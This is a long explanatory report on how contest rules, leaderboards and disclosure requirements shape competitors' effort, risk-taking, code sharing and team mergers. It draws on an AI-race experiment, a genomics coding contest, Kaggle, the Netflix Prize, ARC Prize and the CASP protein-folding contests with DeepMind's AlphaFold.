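Even people who enjoy a leaderboard at first may lose interest when the top scores seem out of reach. *Quizz* (2015) describes an online quiz that collected knowledge from its users. A leaderboard of all-time totals greatly increased participation in the early days, but its overall effect was negative. Participation improved with a leaderboard that counted only the previous week, where the top totals were smaller.

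### Safe and unsafe moves

In these contests, trying harder mostly meant doing more work. An AI company can also move faster by skipping some safety testing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, gives players a similar option. Fernández Domingos and Han had some reason to expect players to use it, since participants in earlier contest experiments often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the money.

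Two players, each in charge of an imaginary company, choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time in every round. A Safe move advances a player by one step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Each move also earns some money:

| Your move | Your earnings if the rival plays Safe | Your earnings if the rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so races last nine rounds on average. The player who has taken more steps when the race ends wins 100 units, worth £2. If the players are tied, each gets 50 units.

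Only a player who wins or ties can suffer from having played Unsafe. That player may have a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. With the 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe half the time would have a 30% chance of a setback.

The prize is so large compared with the other earnings that a single Unsafe move can be a very good bet. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same gets 59 units, 9 from the moves and 50 from the tied race. Playing Unsafe just once wins the race outright and brings in 110.4 units if there is no setback. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, one Unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% risk, so the player can expect about 99 units. But the rival can make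 the same calculation. If both play Unsafe in every round, they tie again, and with the 90% maximum each can expect only about 7 units.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely with the 90% maximum than with the 60% one, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels, and their attitudes to risk made no clear difference. The researchers added the 10% group later because players had not behaved as their model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

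Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who played in 172 pairs. They report that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and also when they had fallen behind. The strength of these two findings depends on the regression:

| Regression | Rival's last move was Unsafe | Each step ahead of the rival |
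| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 0.863 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.106 (not significant) |
| Simple, allowing for the player's first move | 0.832 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| Full | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) |
| Full, allowing for the player's first move | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Preregistered | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |

A positive coefficient means that Unsafe becomes more likely. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe (0.607), and each step ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter (−0.296). The *p* value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

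The simple regressions give one average effect for each factor. The full and preregistered regressions let each effect depend on what had just happened in the race. In those rows, the effect of the rival's move is for a player who had just played Safe and was roughly level, and the effect of position is for a race in which both players had just played Safe.

The evidence that people copied an Unsafe rival is fairly good. The coefficient is positive in all five regressions and clearly significant in four, and it narrowly misses significance in the preregistered one. The evidence that falling behind led people to choose Unsafe is much weaker, even though the paper takes its title from this effect. The coefficient is significant in only one of the five regressions, and barely. In the simple regressions, it is slightly in the opposite direction. In the full regressions, it changes sign for players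 who had just chosen Unsafe, so being ahead was associated with more Unsafe play among them.

Even the copying may not be causal. If one player starts aggressively and the other retaliates, both may play Unsafe for several rounds, and a regression on the previous move will reflect that whole exchange rather than the effect of a single move. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found associations in an exploratory analysis. To learn whether one Unsafe move causes another, an experimenter could secretly replace some of the rivals with a computer that plays Unsafe at random.

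The copying does make sense as a strategy, however. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players gradually adopt whichever strategy earns their neighbours the most. With the 10% maximum, the most successful strategy is always to play Unsafe. With the 60% maximum, it is to play Unsafe first and then copy the rival's previous move, and with the 90% maximum, to play Safe first and then copy. The model reproduces the general differences between the groups, but it fits best when the simulated players behave quite randomly.

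### Applying the results to AI companies

In every group of the AI race experiment, participants could see their rival's moves, earnings, risk and progress. To measure the effect of a public ranking, the researchers would have needed another group that couldn't see the rival's position. Some formal models of AI races predict that rivals take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but this experiment can't test that prediction. Hiding a rival's moves could reduce risk-taking, because players can't copy an Unsafe move they don't see, or increase it, because they can't be reassured by a Safe move and might assume the worst.

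A leaderboard for AI models also shows much less than the players' screens did. It shows how capable each company's model is, but usually not whether the company cut back on safety testing. The better-supported result is that people copy a rival's Unsafe move, but a capability leaderboard doesn't show those moves. It does show position, but the evidence that position affects safety is weak. If companies copy one another's carelessness, they must learn of it elsewhere, such as from a rival's hurried release or from staff who change jobs.

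A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an unsafe AI system could harm many people outside the company that built it, so companies might be less careful than the participants were. But companies also have regulators, customers and reputations to think about, while the participants could lose at most a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

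The findings on effort come from several kinds of contest and are easier to believe, but the contestants were mostly individuals. The average Kaggle team had 1.1 members. A discouraged student can quit more easily than a company that has built data centres and hired thousands of people. Hudja and colleagues tested their participants for the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to keep investing in something because of what has already been spent on it. In the four-player contests, participants with this tendency drew more often, especially when they were behind. If executives have it too, a poor ranking would discourage AI companies less than it discouraged the weaker Kaggle teams.

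Competition among the leading AI developers also looks more like the contests in which a leaderboard increased effort. It has no closing date, so a company that is behind has time to catch up. The lead changes often, as it did on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. These companies are also comparable to the top ten competitors on Kaggle, who submitted more entries after someone raised the top score. A close public ranking would therefore probably make the leading developers work harder, at least on whatever the benchmark measures.

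The 21% figure from Kaggle does not predict the size of the effect on AI companies, because their income does not depend entirely on a final ranking, as a Kaggle prize does. A Kaggle team that falls behind can only work harder or quit, because the organiser has chosen the test. A company can also announce its results on a different benchmark, where it looks better, and most of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 were ones that no rival had highlighted.

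## When do competitors share methods or join forces?

Besides working harder or quitting, a team that has fallen behind can copy a rival's method, if it can find out what that method is, or join another team. Both options depend on the organisers' rules about when methods become public and whether teams may merge.

Competitors reveal their methods only when the contest ends under final disclosure, whereas intermediate disclosure lets rivals read each submitted method during the contest. Suppose the mushroom museum chooses intermediate disclosure, and Amber spends a month teaching its program to use gill colour. Once Amber submits its code, Cobalt can read it that evening, add a small improvement and take first place. The programs improve faster, but Amber has less reason to spend another month on its next idea. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives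 and follow-on reuse*, call this a trade-off between incentives and reuse, and ran an experiment to observe both sides of it.

### Open and closed code in a genomics contest

Boudreau and Lakhani recruited 733 programmers through TopCoder and divided them at random into three groups of equal skill. Participants had two weeks to write a program that could quickly and accurately identify the gene segments making up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, a problem that came from Harvard Medical School. Each group competed separately for $2,000 in prizes.

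In the final-disclosure group, participants could not see one another's code or communicate. In the intermediate-disclosure group, anyone could open the full code of any submission. A mixed group kept its code closed for the first week and opened it for the second. All the groups could see scores and ranks throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of sharing methods separately from the effect of knowing who is ahead.

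| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share who took part | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| Active participants | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people entered when their code would be open to rivals, and those who did made about three submissions each, compared with seven in the closed group. They also reported working 10 hours instead of 14, although only 60% answered that question. The drop in submissions probably exaggerates the drop in effort, because someone who can read rivals' code has less need to test every idea and may also hold back a good version so that nobody copies it.

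Even so, the open group produced a much better program. Of its 33 active participants, 30 read other people's code, and they opened about 34 submissions each. The benefit went to the top scorers. Median scores were similar in the two groups, but a participant needed a score of 94 to be in the top tenth of the open group and only 47 in the closed group.

The open group also tried fewer approaches. Three experts classified each program by which of ten basic techniques it combined, and found 19 combinations in the open group and 27 in the closed one. Boudreau and Lakhani see this as evidence that people converged on whatever was already working. They acknowledge that some of the difference may be because the open group did less work. It tried more new approaches per submission, about one for every five, compared with one for every twelve in the closed group.

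The mixed group fell between the other two on participation, submissions, approaches and best score, and it had the highest median. This is only weak evidence that competitors should explore separately first and pool their work later, because the researchers ran just one contest under each rule. They wanted large groups so that they could see who would choose to enter, which left almost no replication. One lucky idea in the first few days could have raised scores throughout the open group. Boudreau and Lakhani also warn against concluding that open code generally gives better results. If the best approach is hard to find, participants might all settle on a mediocre one.

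The prizes also differed. In the closed group, all the money went to the top five scorers. In the open group, half went to people whose earlier work the top five said they had used, so first place was worth $250 a week instead of $500. That alone could have reduced effort, though the payments for reused work may have kept it from falling further. Because the experiment made sharing compulsory, it doesn't show when rivals would choose to share.

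### Joining another team

Kaggle contestants can merge their teams during a contest, as long as each team has already made at least one submission. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Teamwork in Contests*, studied 149 contests with an average prize of about $48,000. Only 8% of the teams had more than one member, but these teams took first place about 60% of the time.

Good players may be more likely to find partners, so Lemus and Marshall compared people's scores before and after they joined a team with those of similar people who stayed alone. Teamwork raised scores by 0.04 to 0.1 standard deviations. For comparison, the typical gap between the winner and the person in 40th place is about 0.05. Also correcting for the possibility that people join teams when they expect to benefit reduces the estimate to between 0.02 and 0.03. Team members did not submit more often than before, so the improvement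 came from better submissions.

These figures leave out the 8.4% of teams that never submitted anything after forming. Teams were more likely to submit nothing when their members' earlier scores were far apart. Kaggle doesn't let a team split up once it has made a submission, so joining an unreliable partner can end a person's participation in the contest.

Teams that merge must also divide the prize. Suppose Cobalt and Jade each have a 20% chance of winning the museum's $12,000, which is worth an average of $2,400 to each. If merging gives them a 40% chance, each half of the prize is still worth $2,400, so they gain nothing. If it gives them a 60% chance, each half is worth $3,600, or about $3,300 after allowing for an 8.4% risk of failure. They should then merge only if each would accept less than $900 for the trouble of doing so. Equal partners therefore need a merger to more than double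 their chances. This is much easier for two teams that would almost certainly lose on their own than for a team that is already in front.

Lemus and Marshall modeled this decision and estimated that forming a team costs 52% of the prize on average, including finding a partner and checking that they are any good. They inferred this cost from how few teams formed rather than observing it directly. Their model also assumes that the cost lies between zero and the whole prize, so an average near half is unsurprising. The safer conclusion is that something substantial discourages people from teaming up, even though teams do better.

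In the model, greater competitive pressure leads to more teams. Lemus and Marshall simulated greater pressure by lengthening the contests, which gave rivals more chances to overtake. More teams formed, as expected with more time, but the number formed per day also rose. Nobody has tested this by lengthening real contests. The result does fit the incentives, because a person who is less likely to win alone gives up less by sharing the prize.

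An accurate leaderboard seems to help competitors find partners. In Kaggle contests where the public ranking predicted the final one better, people formed teams earlier and after fewer submissions of their own. They also tended to join people with similar scores. A stranger's promises are hard to check, but a reliable score shows what that person can do, and two people with similar scores can more easily agree to split a prize equally.

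### The Netflix Prize

The best-known mergers happened during the Netflix Prize. In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix's (2006) rules required the winner to hand over its code with a licence to use it, and to describe the method well enough for another specialist to reproduce the results. Netflix would publish the description but not the code. The licence was non-exclusive, so the winners could still sell their method to others. Donoho's label for the contest, a "Proprietary-Methods Challenge", therefore fits the code better than the methods.

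Netflix also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year, on the same conditions, to the team that had improved most on the previous year's best result. In 2007 and 2008 the leading team therefore had to explain its method to its rivals while the million-dollar prize was still unclaimed. This made the contest resemble the mixed group in the genomics experiment, since competitors worked in private for most of the year and then read the leader's report.

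Some teams in the Netflix Prize shared more than they had to. Participants exchanged ideas and even code on a forum Netflix set up, according to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009). Brandyn Webb, who competed as Simon Funk, climbed to fourth place and then described his method in detail on his website. The method represented each film and each customer as a list of numbers, and predicted a rating from how well the two lists matched. Versions of this technique, called matrix factorisation, became the most successful methods in the contest.

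BellKor, a team from AT&T's research laboratory, won the first Progress Prize with an improvement of 8.43%. It was comfortably ahead until the last two days, when the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and jumped to second. BellKor responded by submitting its best work, which it had kept in reserve, but before the new score appeared, its two other serious rivals merged and drew level. Other teams offered to join BellKor, but as the leader it had the least to gain from splitting the prize, and it refused. It then improved its entry once more and finished just ahead of a merged team on 8.38%.

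### How rivals used the published reports

Joseph Sill, an analyst who had left his job at a hedge fund, joined the contest nearly two years after it began. In *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010), he describes BellKor's report as a road map to the top of the leaderboard. It was still hard to follow, because BellKor had blended more than 100 models and the published papers left out small tricks that could determine success or failure. Sill sometimes spent weeks working out a single trick. He eventually got stuck a little below 40th place, among more than 5,000 teams.

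He then applied to join the Grand Prize Team, which two earlier rivals had founded. Its members had worked out in advance how to divide the prize. The founders would keep a third, and newcomers would share the rest according to how much each reduced the team's error. The team initially needed to reduce that error by 92 ten-thousandths of a star, so each ten-thousandth was worth about $7,000. Sill's method for blending models contributed more than ten of these.

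The agreement depended on an exact score. The captain could add a newcomer's predictions to the team's blend and measure the improvement, sometimes without knowing how the newcomer had produced them. In most joint research, people can argue about who contributed what. Combining predictions worked well because different methods make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A model that used only the day of the week on which a customer had rated a film predicted ratings very badly by itself, but it could still improve a blend.

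By the spring of 2009, two teams were tied for first place in the Netflix Prize with an error of 0.8596, and the prize required a leaderboard score of 0.8563. One was BellKor, which had already joined forces with two Austrian students. The other was Pragmatic Theory, two men from Quebec with full-time jobs and no formal training in machine learning. After weeks of tiny improvements, the two teams merged in June and reached 0.8558.

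Under the rules, that score gave the remaining competitors 30 days to beat it, and they could see exactly how far behind they were. The Grand Prize Team merged with another new coalition on equal terms, which halved what Sill could expect to earn. The resulting group of 30 people called itself The Ensemble and kept its name off the leaderboard until less than a day remained, partly because its members feared that the leaders would recruit more people if they felt threatened. Both teams finished with the same error on the hidden test data, 0.8567, and BellKor's coalition won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

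Sill thinks The Ensemble's entry contained more of BellKor's original work than BellKor's entry contained of The Ensemble's, because BellKor had to publish two papers to win its Progress Prizes. Publishing therefore nearly cost BellKor the million dollars. But BellKor had already collected the Progress Prizes, and its members were researchers, who had other reasons to publish.

The Netflix Prize is good evidence that fierce rivals will cooperate when none of them can win alone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*, both finalists were coalitions of teams that had to combine to stay in the race. But the two large groups that resulted worked harder than before and hid more from each other, and The Ensemble's members worked around the clock in the final week.

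Netflix used the contest's early results more than the late ones. Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, a paper written at Netflix, reports that the company put two algorithms from BellKor's first winning blend into its service. One was a form of matrix factorisation and the other a type of neural network that a separate group of researchers had adapted for the contest. Netflix also tested some new methods from the final solution, which blended hundreds of models, but decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. The company's interests had also moved beyond predicting ratings. The internet radio service Pandora adopted some of the contest's ideas too, its chief technical officer told IEEE Spectrum in 2009.

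### Open code as a condition of winning

To win money in ARC Prize, a team must publish its code, not just a description of its method. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) explains that the leading companies had mostly stopped publishing their best research, and that the organisers wanted to reward people who still shared theirs. In the 2025 contest, teams could follow provisional scores throughout but published their solutions only after the deadline, which is final disclosure (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The milestone prizes of 2026 added some earlier sharing.

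In 2024 the best-scoring team, MindsAI, was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its solution. It reached 55.5% on the private test, while the ARChitects won the top prize with 53.5%. MindsAI gave up a share of $50,000 in prizes for the best scores, and everyone else lost the chance to study the strongest entry. An organiser can't make a team share its method if the team would rather keep it private than take the money.

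The organisers also paid for explanations, offering $75,000 for the best papers in both 2024 and 2025, more than they guaranteed for the best scores. The number of papers rose from 47 to 90, while the number of teams barely changed. Code shows other teams exactly what a program does, but a good paper can save them weeks of working out why, as Sill had to do with BellKor's methods.

Later entrants reused what earlier ones had published. The 2025 winner, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' work. Both used test-time training, in which a program briefly trains on the examples in a new puzzle before answering it. Reuse can also keep a field using one approach for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a predecessor contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and that this approach dominated for the next three years. Perhaps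 nobody had a better idea, but the genomics experiment suggests that people also find it easier to improve a known approach than to look for a new one.

ARC Prize released far better results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test, up from NVARC's winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. Four teams passed 85%, and all the winning solutions are open source. Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). It would be wrong to credit the disclosure rule with the whole improvement, because AI models that anyone can download also became much more capable during that year, and nobody ran the same contest with closed code for comparison.

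The US government has attached a similar condition to much larger prizes. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair software security flaws without human help. First prize was $4 million. Finalists had to open-source their systems, but only after the final, so they could not copy one another's finished systems during it. Because published code may go unused, DARPA also set aside money for teams that helped put the tools to use in real software.

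The organisers of the DREAM challenges, a long-running series of biomedical contests, have let competitors share their work at different stages. In a 2012 contest to predict the survival of breast cancer patients, entrants could read and reuse one another's code while the contest was running. The winners' reward was a paper in a leading journal. That suits academics, who can benefit when others build on their work, provided they get the credit. In a later contest on reading mammograms, teams first competed for cash, then the organisers invited the leading teams to combine their programs. No single program matched the radiologists. Adding the combined programs to the radiologists' judgments produced slightly fewer false alarms than the radiologists had alone.

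### What lasts after the contest

Published methods tend to last longer than the partnerships that produced them. NVARC could use the ARChitects' work without meeting them, and Netflix was still using the two algorithms from 2007 six years later. On Kaggle, by contrast, 84.3% of the people who joined a team did so only once. Some may have regretted teaming up, as Lemus and Marshall suggest, but others may have had little reason to enter another contest. People who had worked in teams tended to do better in later contests, perhaps because they had learned from their partners, or only because better players are more likely to join teams.

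The Netflix coalitions followed the same pattern. The teams had merged to win a particular prize, and once Netflix awarded it, they had no shared target and little reason to stay together. Sill and some of his teammates later wrote a paper together, and the contest brought him paid consulting work. Martin Piotte, one of the two men from Quebec, told Sill that he might take up another hobby.

### Companies that stay outside

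A company that sells an AI model has much more to lose from disclosure than Piotte did. If it wins a contest with an open-code rule, its competitors can copy the method and sell the result. To justify entering, the prize would have to be worth more than the lead the company gets from keeping its method secret. ARC Prize offered $700,000 for reaching 85% in 2025, which is a lot for a small team but very little for companies that spend billions of dollars a year on AI.

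Such a company can also get much of the publicity from ARC Prize's separate leaderboard for commercial models, without entering the competition. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked with the foundation to verify their systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also took part in the AI Cyber Challenge without competing. They gave entrants access to their models, so a team could publish everything it had built while the model it relied on stayed closed.

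Companies face obstacles besides disclosure. Competition entries must run without internet access, so a company would have to give the organisers its model to run on their computers. Entries must also be cheap to run. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives a limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, while ARC Prize reports that testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000. These are different tests, but the largest commercial models could hardly compete on a $50 budget even if their owners were happy to publish everything.

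Some companies do enter, and they tend to sell something else. NVARC was a team from NVIDIA, which earns most of its money from computer chips. Publishing a method for training models does little harm to that business and might even help sell chips. BellKor's founders worked for AT&T, a telephone company that had no film recommendation business to protect. The Ensemble included people from Opera Solutions, a consulting firm, for which a famous result was good advertising. These cases are too few to prove a rule, but they are consistent with the companies' incentives.

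The Human Genome Project is a larger example of the same split. Boudreau and Lakhani describe how more than 30 laboratories agreed to publish genetic sequences within 24 hours of finding them, in return for stable funding. The laboratories could share their results at once because their income didn't depend on finishing first. Celera, a competing company, wanted to sell access to its data and did not follow the rule, but it still used the public sequences in its own version of the genome. Similarly, an AI company that stays out of an open contest can read every winning entry and use what it learns without sharing its own work with the winners.

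## What happened when a company entered the protein-folding competition?

Celera used the Human Genome Project's data without joining the project, whereas DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, competed alongside other research groups. In 2018 it entered CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. It won that year and again in 2020, and rival groups have since had several years to catch up.

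A protein is a chain of amino acids that must fold into the right three-dimensional shape to do its job. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle using a small pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule. Scientists can easily find the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so they would much rather calculate it from the sequence. A computer can't try every possible shape because that would take longer than the age of the universe, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

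Prediction methods therefore learn from the protein structures that scientists already know, which laboratories deposit in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind could draw on about 170,000 known structures for its program AlphaFold, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. DeepMind trained the version that won in 2020 entirely on public data, which the university groups could also use.

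### How CASP works

CASP has run every two years since 1994. At the organisers' request, laboratories contribute structures they are about to solve or publish and keep the answers confidential, while the organisers release only the amino-acid sequences. Entrants typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Some of the structures have not yet been solved when the sequences are released, which makes this an unusually secure hidden test set. Laboratories that contribute structures can become co-authors of papers about the results. They supplied 1,300 structures over the first sixteen rounds.

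Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures, and they may not compete in the parts they judge. The groups then meet to discuss their methods. CASP (2026) gives no recognition and no conference talk to a group that doesn't submit an abstract describing its method. This matters to academics because CASP is where their field decides whose method works. Richard and colleagues say that taking part is as much a mandate as an incentive. But an abstract can be short, and the rule doesn't require anyone to publish code.

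The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the predicted structure is in the right place. A random prediction gets about 20, and one with the right overall shape gets about 50. A score above 90 means the small details are right too.

### The 2018 contest

AlphaFold came first in 2018 in the category for the hardest proteins, which don't resemble any known structure. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a Harvard research fellow who had entered his own program, compared the results with the average improvement over the previous few contests. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had improved by about that much, and AlphaFold by about twice as much. The gap was unusually large for CASP, but AlphaFold had the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins, and Zhang's group was not far behind when the easier proteins were counted too.

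Most of the strong entrants relied on the same clue. Related proteins have slightly different sequences, and if two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. Zhang's group used this clue to predict which positions touched, and fed its predictions into sophisticated folding software. Jinbo Xu's group predicted how far apart the positions were, which is more informative, but its folding software was simple. AlphaFold estimated the probability of every possible distance, then looked for the shape that best fitted those estimates.

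AlQuraishi thinks Xu's and Zhang's groups knew enough between them to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold. They didn't combine their ideas because they worked separately and largely in secret. He partly blames CASP's timetable. Groups guarded their discoveries until the results came out, so the field pooled its knowledge only once every two years, while machine learning researchers shared theirs every few months. DeepMind's team of about ten people could exchange ideas all the time.

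The academics at the meeting at first reacted to the result with what AlQuraishi describes as widespread "existential angst". Many feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them, then felt relieved that its ideas were close to their own, and then attributed its success to Alphabet's money. Some, especially the younger ones, wondered whether to move to a company or work on a problem DeepMind was unlikely to tackle.

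DeepMind behaved much like an academic group at the meeting. It had no plans to release its code, but it gave two talks and answered questions freely at a poster session. Many groups learned enough to reproduce its results right away. DeepMind later published its own account of the method in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues). Before the next contest, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had a very similar system, trRosetta.

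### The 2020 contest

The gap between DeepMind and the academics grew enormously after the academics had DeepMind's method, which suggests that slow sharing had not been their main handicap. DeepMind returned in 2020 with a redesigned program, AlphaFold 2, which had a median score of 92.4 and the best prediction for 88 of the 97 proteins. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, writes that he had not expected scores above 90 on most proteins until the late 2020s.

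The official ranking adds up how many standard deviations each entry is above the average on each protein. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and Baker's group came second with 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* counts 145 other entries. The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains, and AlQuraishi agreed.

He gives most of the credit to the people on DeepMind's team, and some to how the company organised them. They were experienced professionals with few administrative duties, and they all worked on one system, whereas university groups depend on students who leave after a few years and who each need their own result. Money and computing power also helped. Universities could not have gained any of these advantages by exchanging ideas with each other faster.

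DeepMind also shared much less than it had two years earlier. AlQuraishi complained that its talk had almost no detail and fell short of the standards of academic communication. Blopig, the blog of a protein research group at Oxford, warned that the full method might not appear for more than a year. DeepMind had followed the rules by submitting an abstract and giving a talk.

But the score itself was useful information, because it showed everyone for the first time that a program could predict structures this accurately. Minkyung Baek, Baker and their colleagues then built RoseTTAFold, a program that used ideas related to those DeepMind had outlined and approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. They posted a paper about it in June 2021, and DeepMind published its own paper and code the following month. DeepMind had already intended to publish, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether RoseTTAFold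 made it hurry.

### What DeepMind released, and when

DeepMind shared a great deal about AlphaFold 2 in 2021, including more than 70 pages of explanation and several thousand lines of code, which Blopig's *AlphaFold 2 is here* welcomed. DeepMind also released the trained model and opened a free database, which grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. The release left out the training code and some of the processed training data, so researchers could run AlphaFold 2 but couldn't easily train a new version from scratch.

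AlQuraishi and two colleagues founded the OpenFold project in 2021 to supply the missing parts. The alignments, tables that line up related protein sequences to show which positions change together, required the most computing. OpenFold recomputed them with four million hours of donated computing time and published them along with its own training code. When the team retrained the model, they also found that it reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of the training time. Meta used parts of OpenFold's design in its own protein model.

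AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024. It could also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including potential drugs, which made it more valuable commercially. Researchers could use it through a public server, but DeepMind did not at first release the trained model. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, said the company had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's plans for commercial drug discovery, which Alphabet pursues through another subsidiary, Isomorphic Labs. Later in 2024, DeepMind released code for running the model, and academics can now request the trained model for some non-commercial uses.

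| System | What outsiders got at first | What DeepMind held back at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | A detailed explanation of the method | Code |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Scores and a general talk | Code and most details |
| AlphaFold 2, 2021 | Paper, code, trained model and database | Training code, some processed data and commercial use |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Use through a public server | Code and trained model |

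CASP's rules can't explain these differences, because they required only an abstract. DeepMind's commercial interests explain more. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, AlphaFold 2 brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, reportedly caused friction inside the company by giving it away. By 2024 Alphabet had a drug business that the same openness could hurt. But commercial interests don't explain everything. DeepMind was more secretive in late 2020 than in 2021, perhaps only because it wanted to publish in a leading journal first.

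### Rivals who joined forces

In 2018 AlQuraishi criticised drug companies for letting an outsider beat them at a problem so close to their business. Several of them later helped to pay for OpenFold because they did not want to depend on Google. They get a say in its research priorities and early access to its models, which OpenFold then releases to everyone along with the code and training data. The drug companies compete with one another, but they all gain from having an alternative to Google, which belongs to the same group as Isomorphic Labs. The trailing teams in the Netflix Prize had merged for a similar reason.

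Other groups rebuilt AlphaFold 3 as well. Tamarind Bio runs such models for customers, and its catalogue, *Structure Prediction*, lists Boltz-2 and Chai-1 as reproductions alongside OpenFold3. By 2026 some open models had overtaken the original on one of the hardest tasks, predicting how an antibody attaches to its target. In Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, three open models succeeded on between 67.1% and 76.1% of 172 test cases, compared with a published figure of 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. Tamarind had expected disappointing results, because many earlier models had done worse in independent tests than their developers had reported.

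The CASP results also show how far other groups have caught up. In 2024, 110 groups from 22 countries took part. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them used some version of AlphaFold, and that in most categories the best group did slightly better than AlphaFold alone. The organisers could make this comparison because AlphaFold 3 had a public server.

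In the same round, a team called MassiveFold generated about 8,000 candidate structures for each of many proteins and gave them to all the entrants. This generally didn't improve the best predictions, but it helped some of the weaker groups. In the genomics contest with open code, the top scorers gained most. This may be because a strong group can generate its own candidate structures, so free ones mainly help groups with less computing power or experience, whereas a rival's code may contain an idea that a strong group has missed.

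Basing so many entries on one program could narrow the field's research. AlQuraishi made a related point in 2020. He thought that if DeepMind had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have published a wider range of ideas along the way, some of them useful for other problems, though he still preferred to have AlphaFold 2.

The organisers have responded by choosing harder problems. In its call for new test structures, CASP said that a protein was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could model it well. The 2026 round had a new category for antibodies and other immune proteins. It also covered RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Neural networks had done no better than older methods on RNA in 2024.

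The results came out at a meeting in Rome at the end of November 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, as Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best of the structures they produce.

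CASP has also tried to get groups talking between contests. *Engaging the Community* (Elofsson, Kretsch and colleagues, 2025) describes online seminars that began in 2023 because people had exchanged little in the year and a half between contest seasons. AlQuraishi had complained about the same lack of exchange in 2018. The seminars make it easier to share ideas early, but a group that expects to win can still withhold its best ideas until the deadline.

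### Who pays for the test

CASP has long depended on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, but it has also had help from Google DeepMind, the company that gained most from the contest. In July 2025 the organisers announced that they had run into funding difficulties and that DeepMind had made a "one-time unrestricted gift", according to CASP's *Message Board* (2025).

The gift had no conditions, and independent assessors judge entries against laboratory results that a sponsor can't change. It might still look like a conflict of interest, especially as CASP's website lists John Jumper, one of AlphaFold's creators, on its scientific advisory board under his DeepMind affiliation, but Baker sits on the same board. Running out of money is probably a greater danger to CASP than a sponsor's influence.

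### Private data and private models

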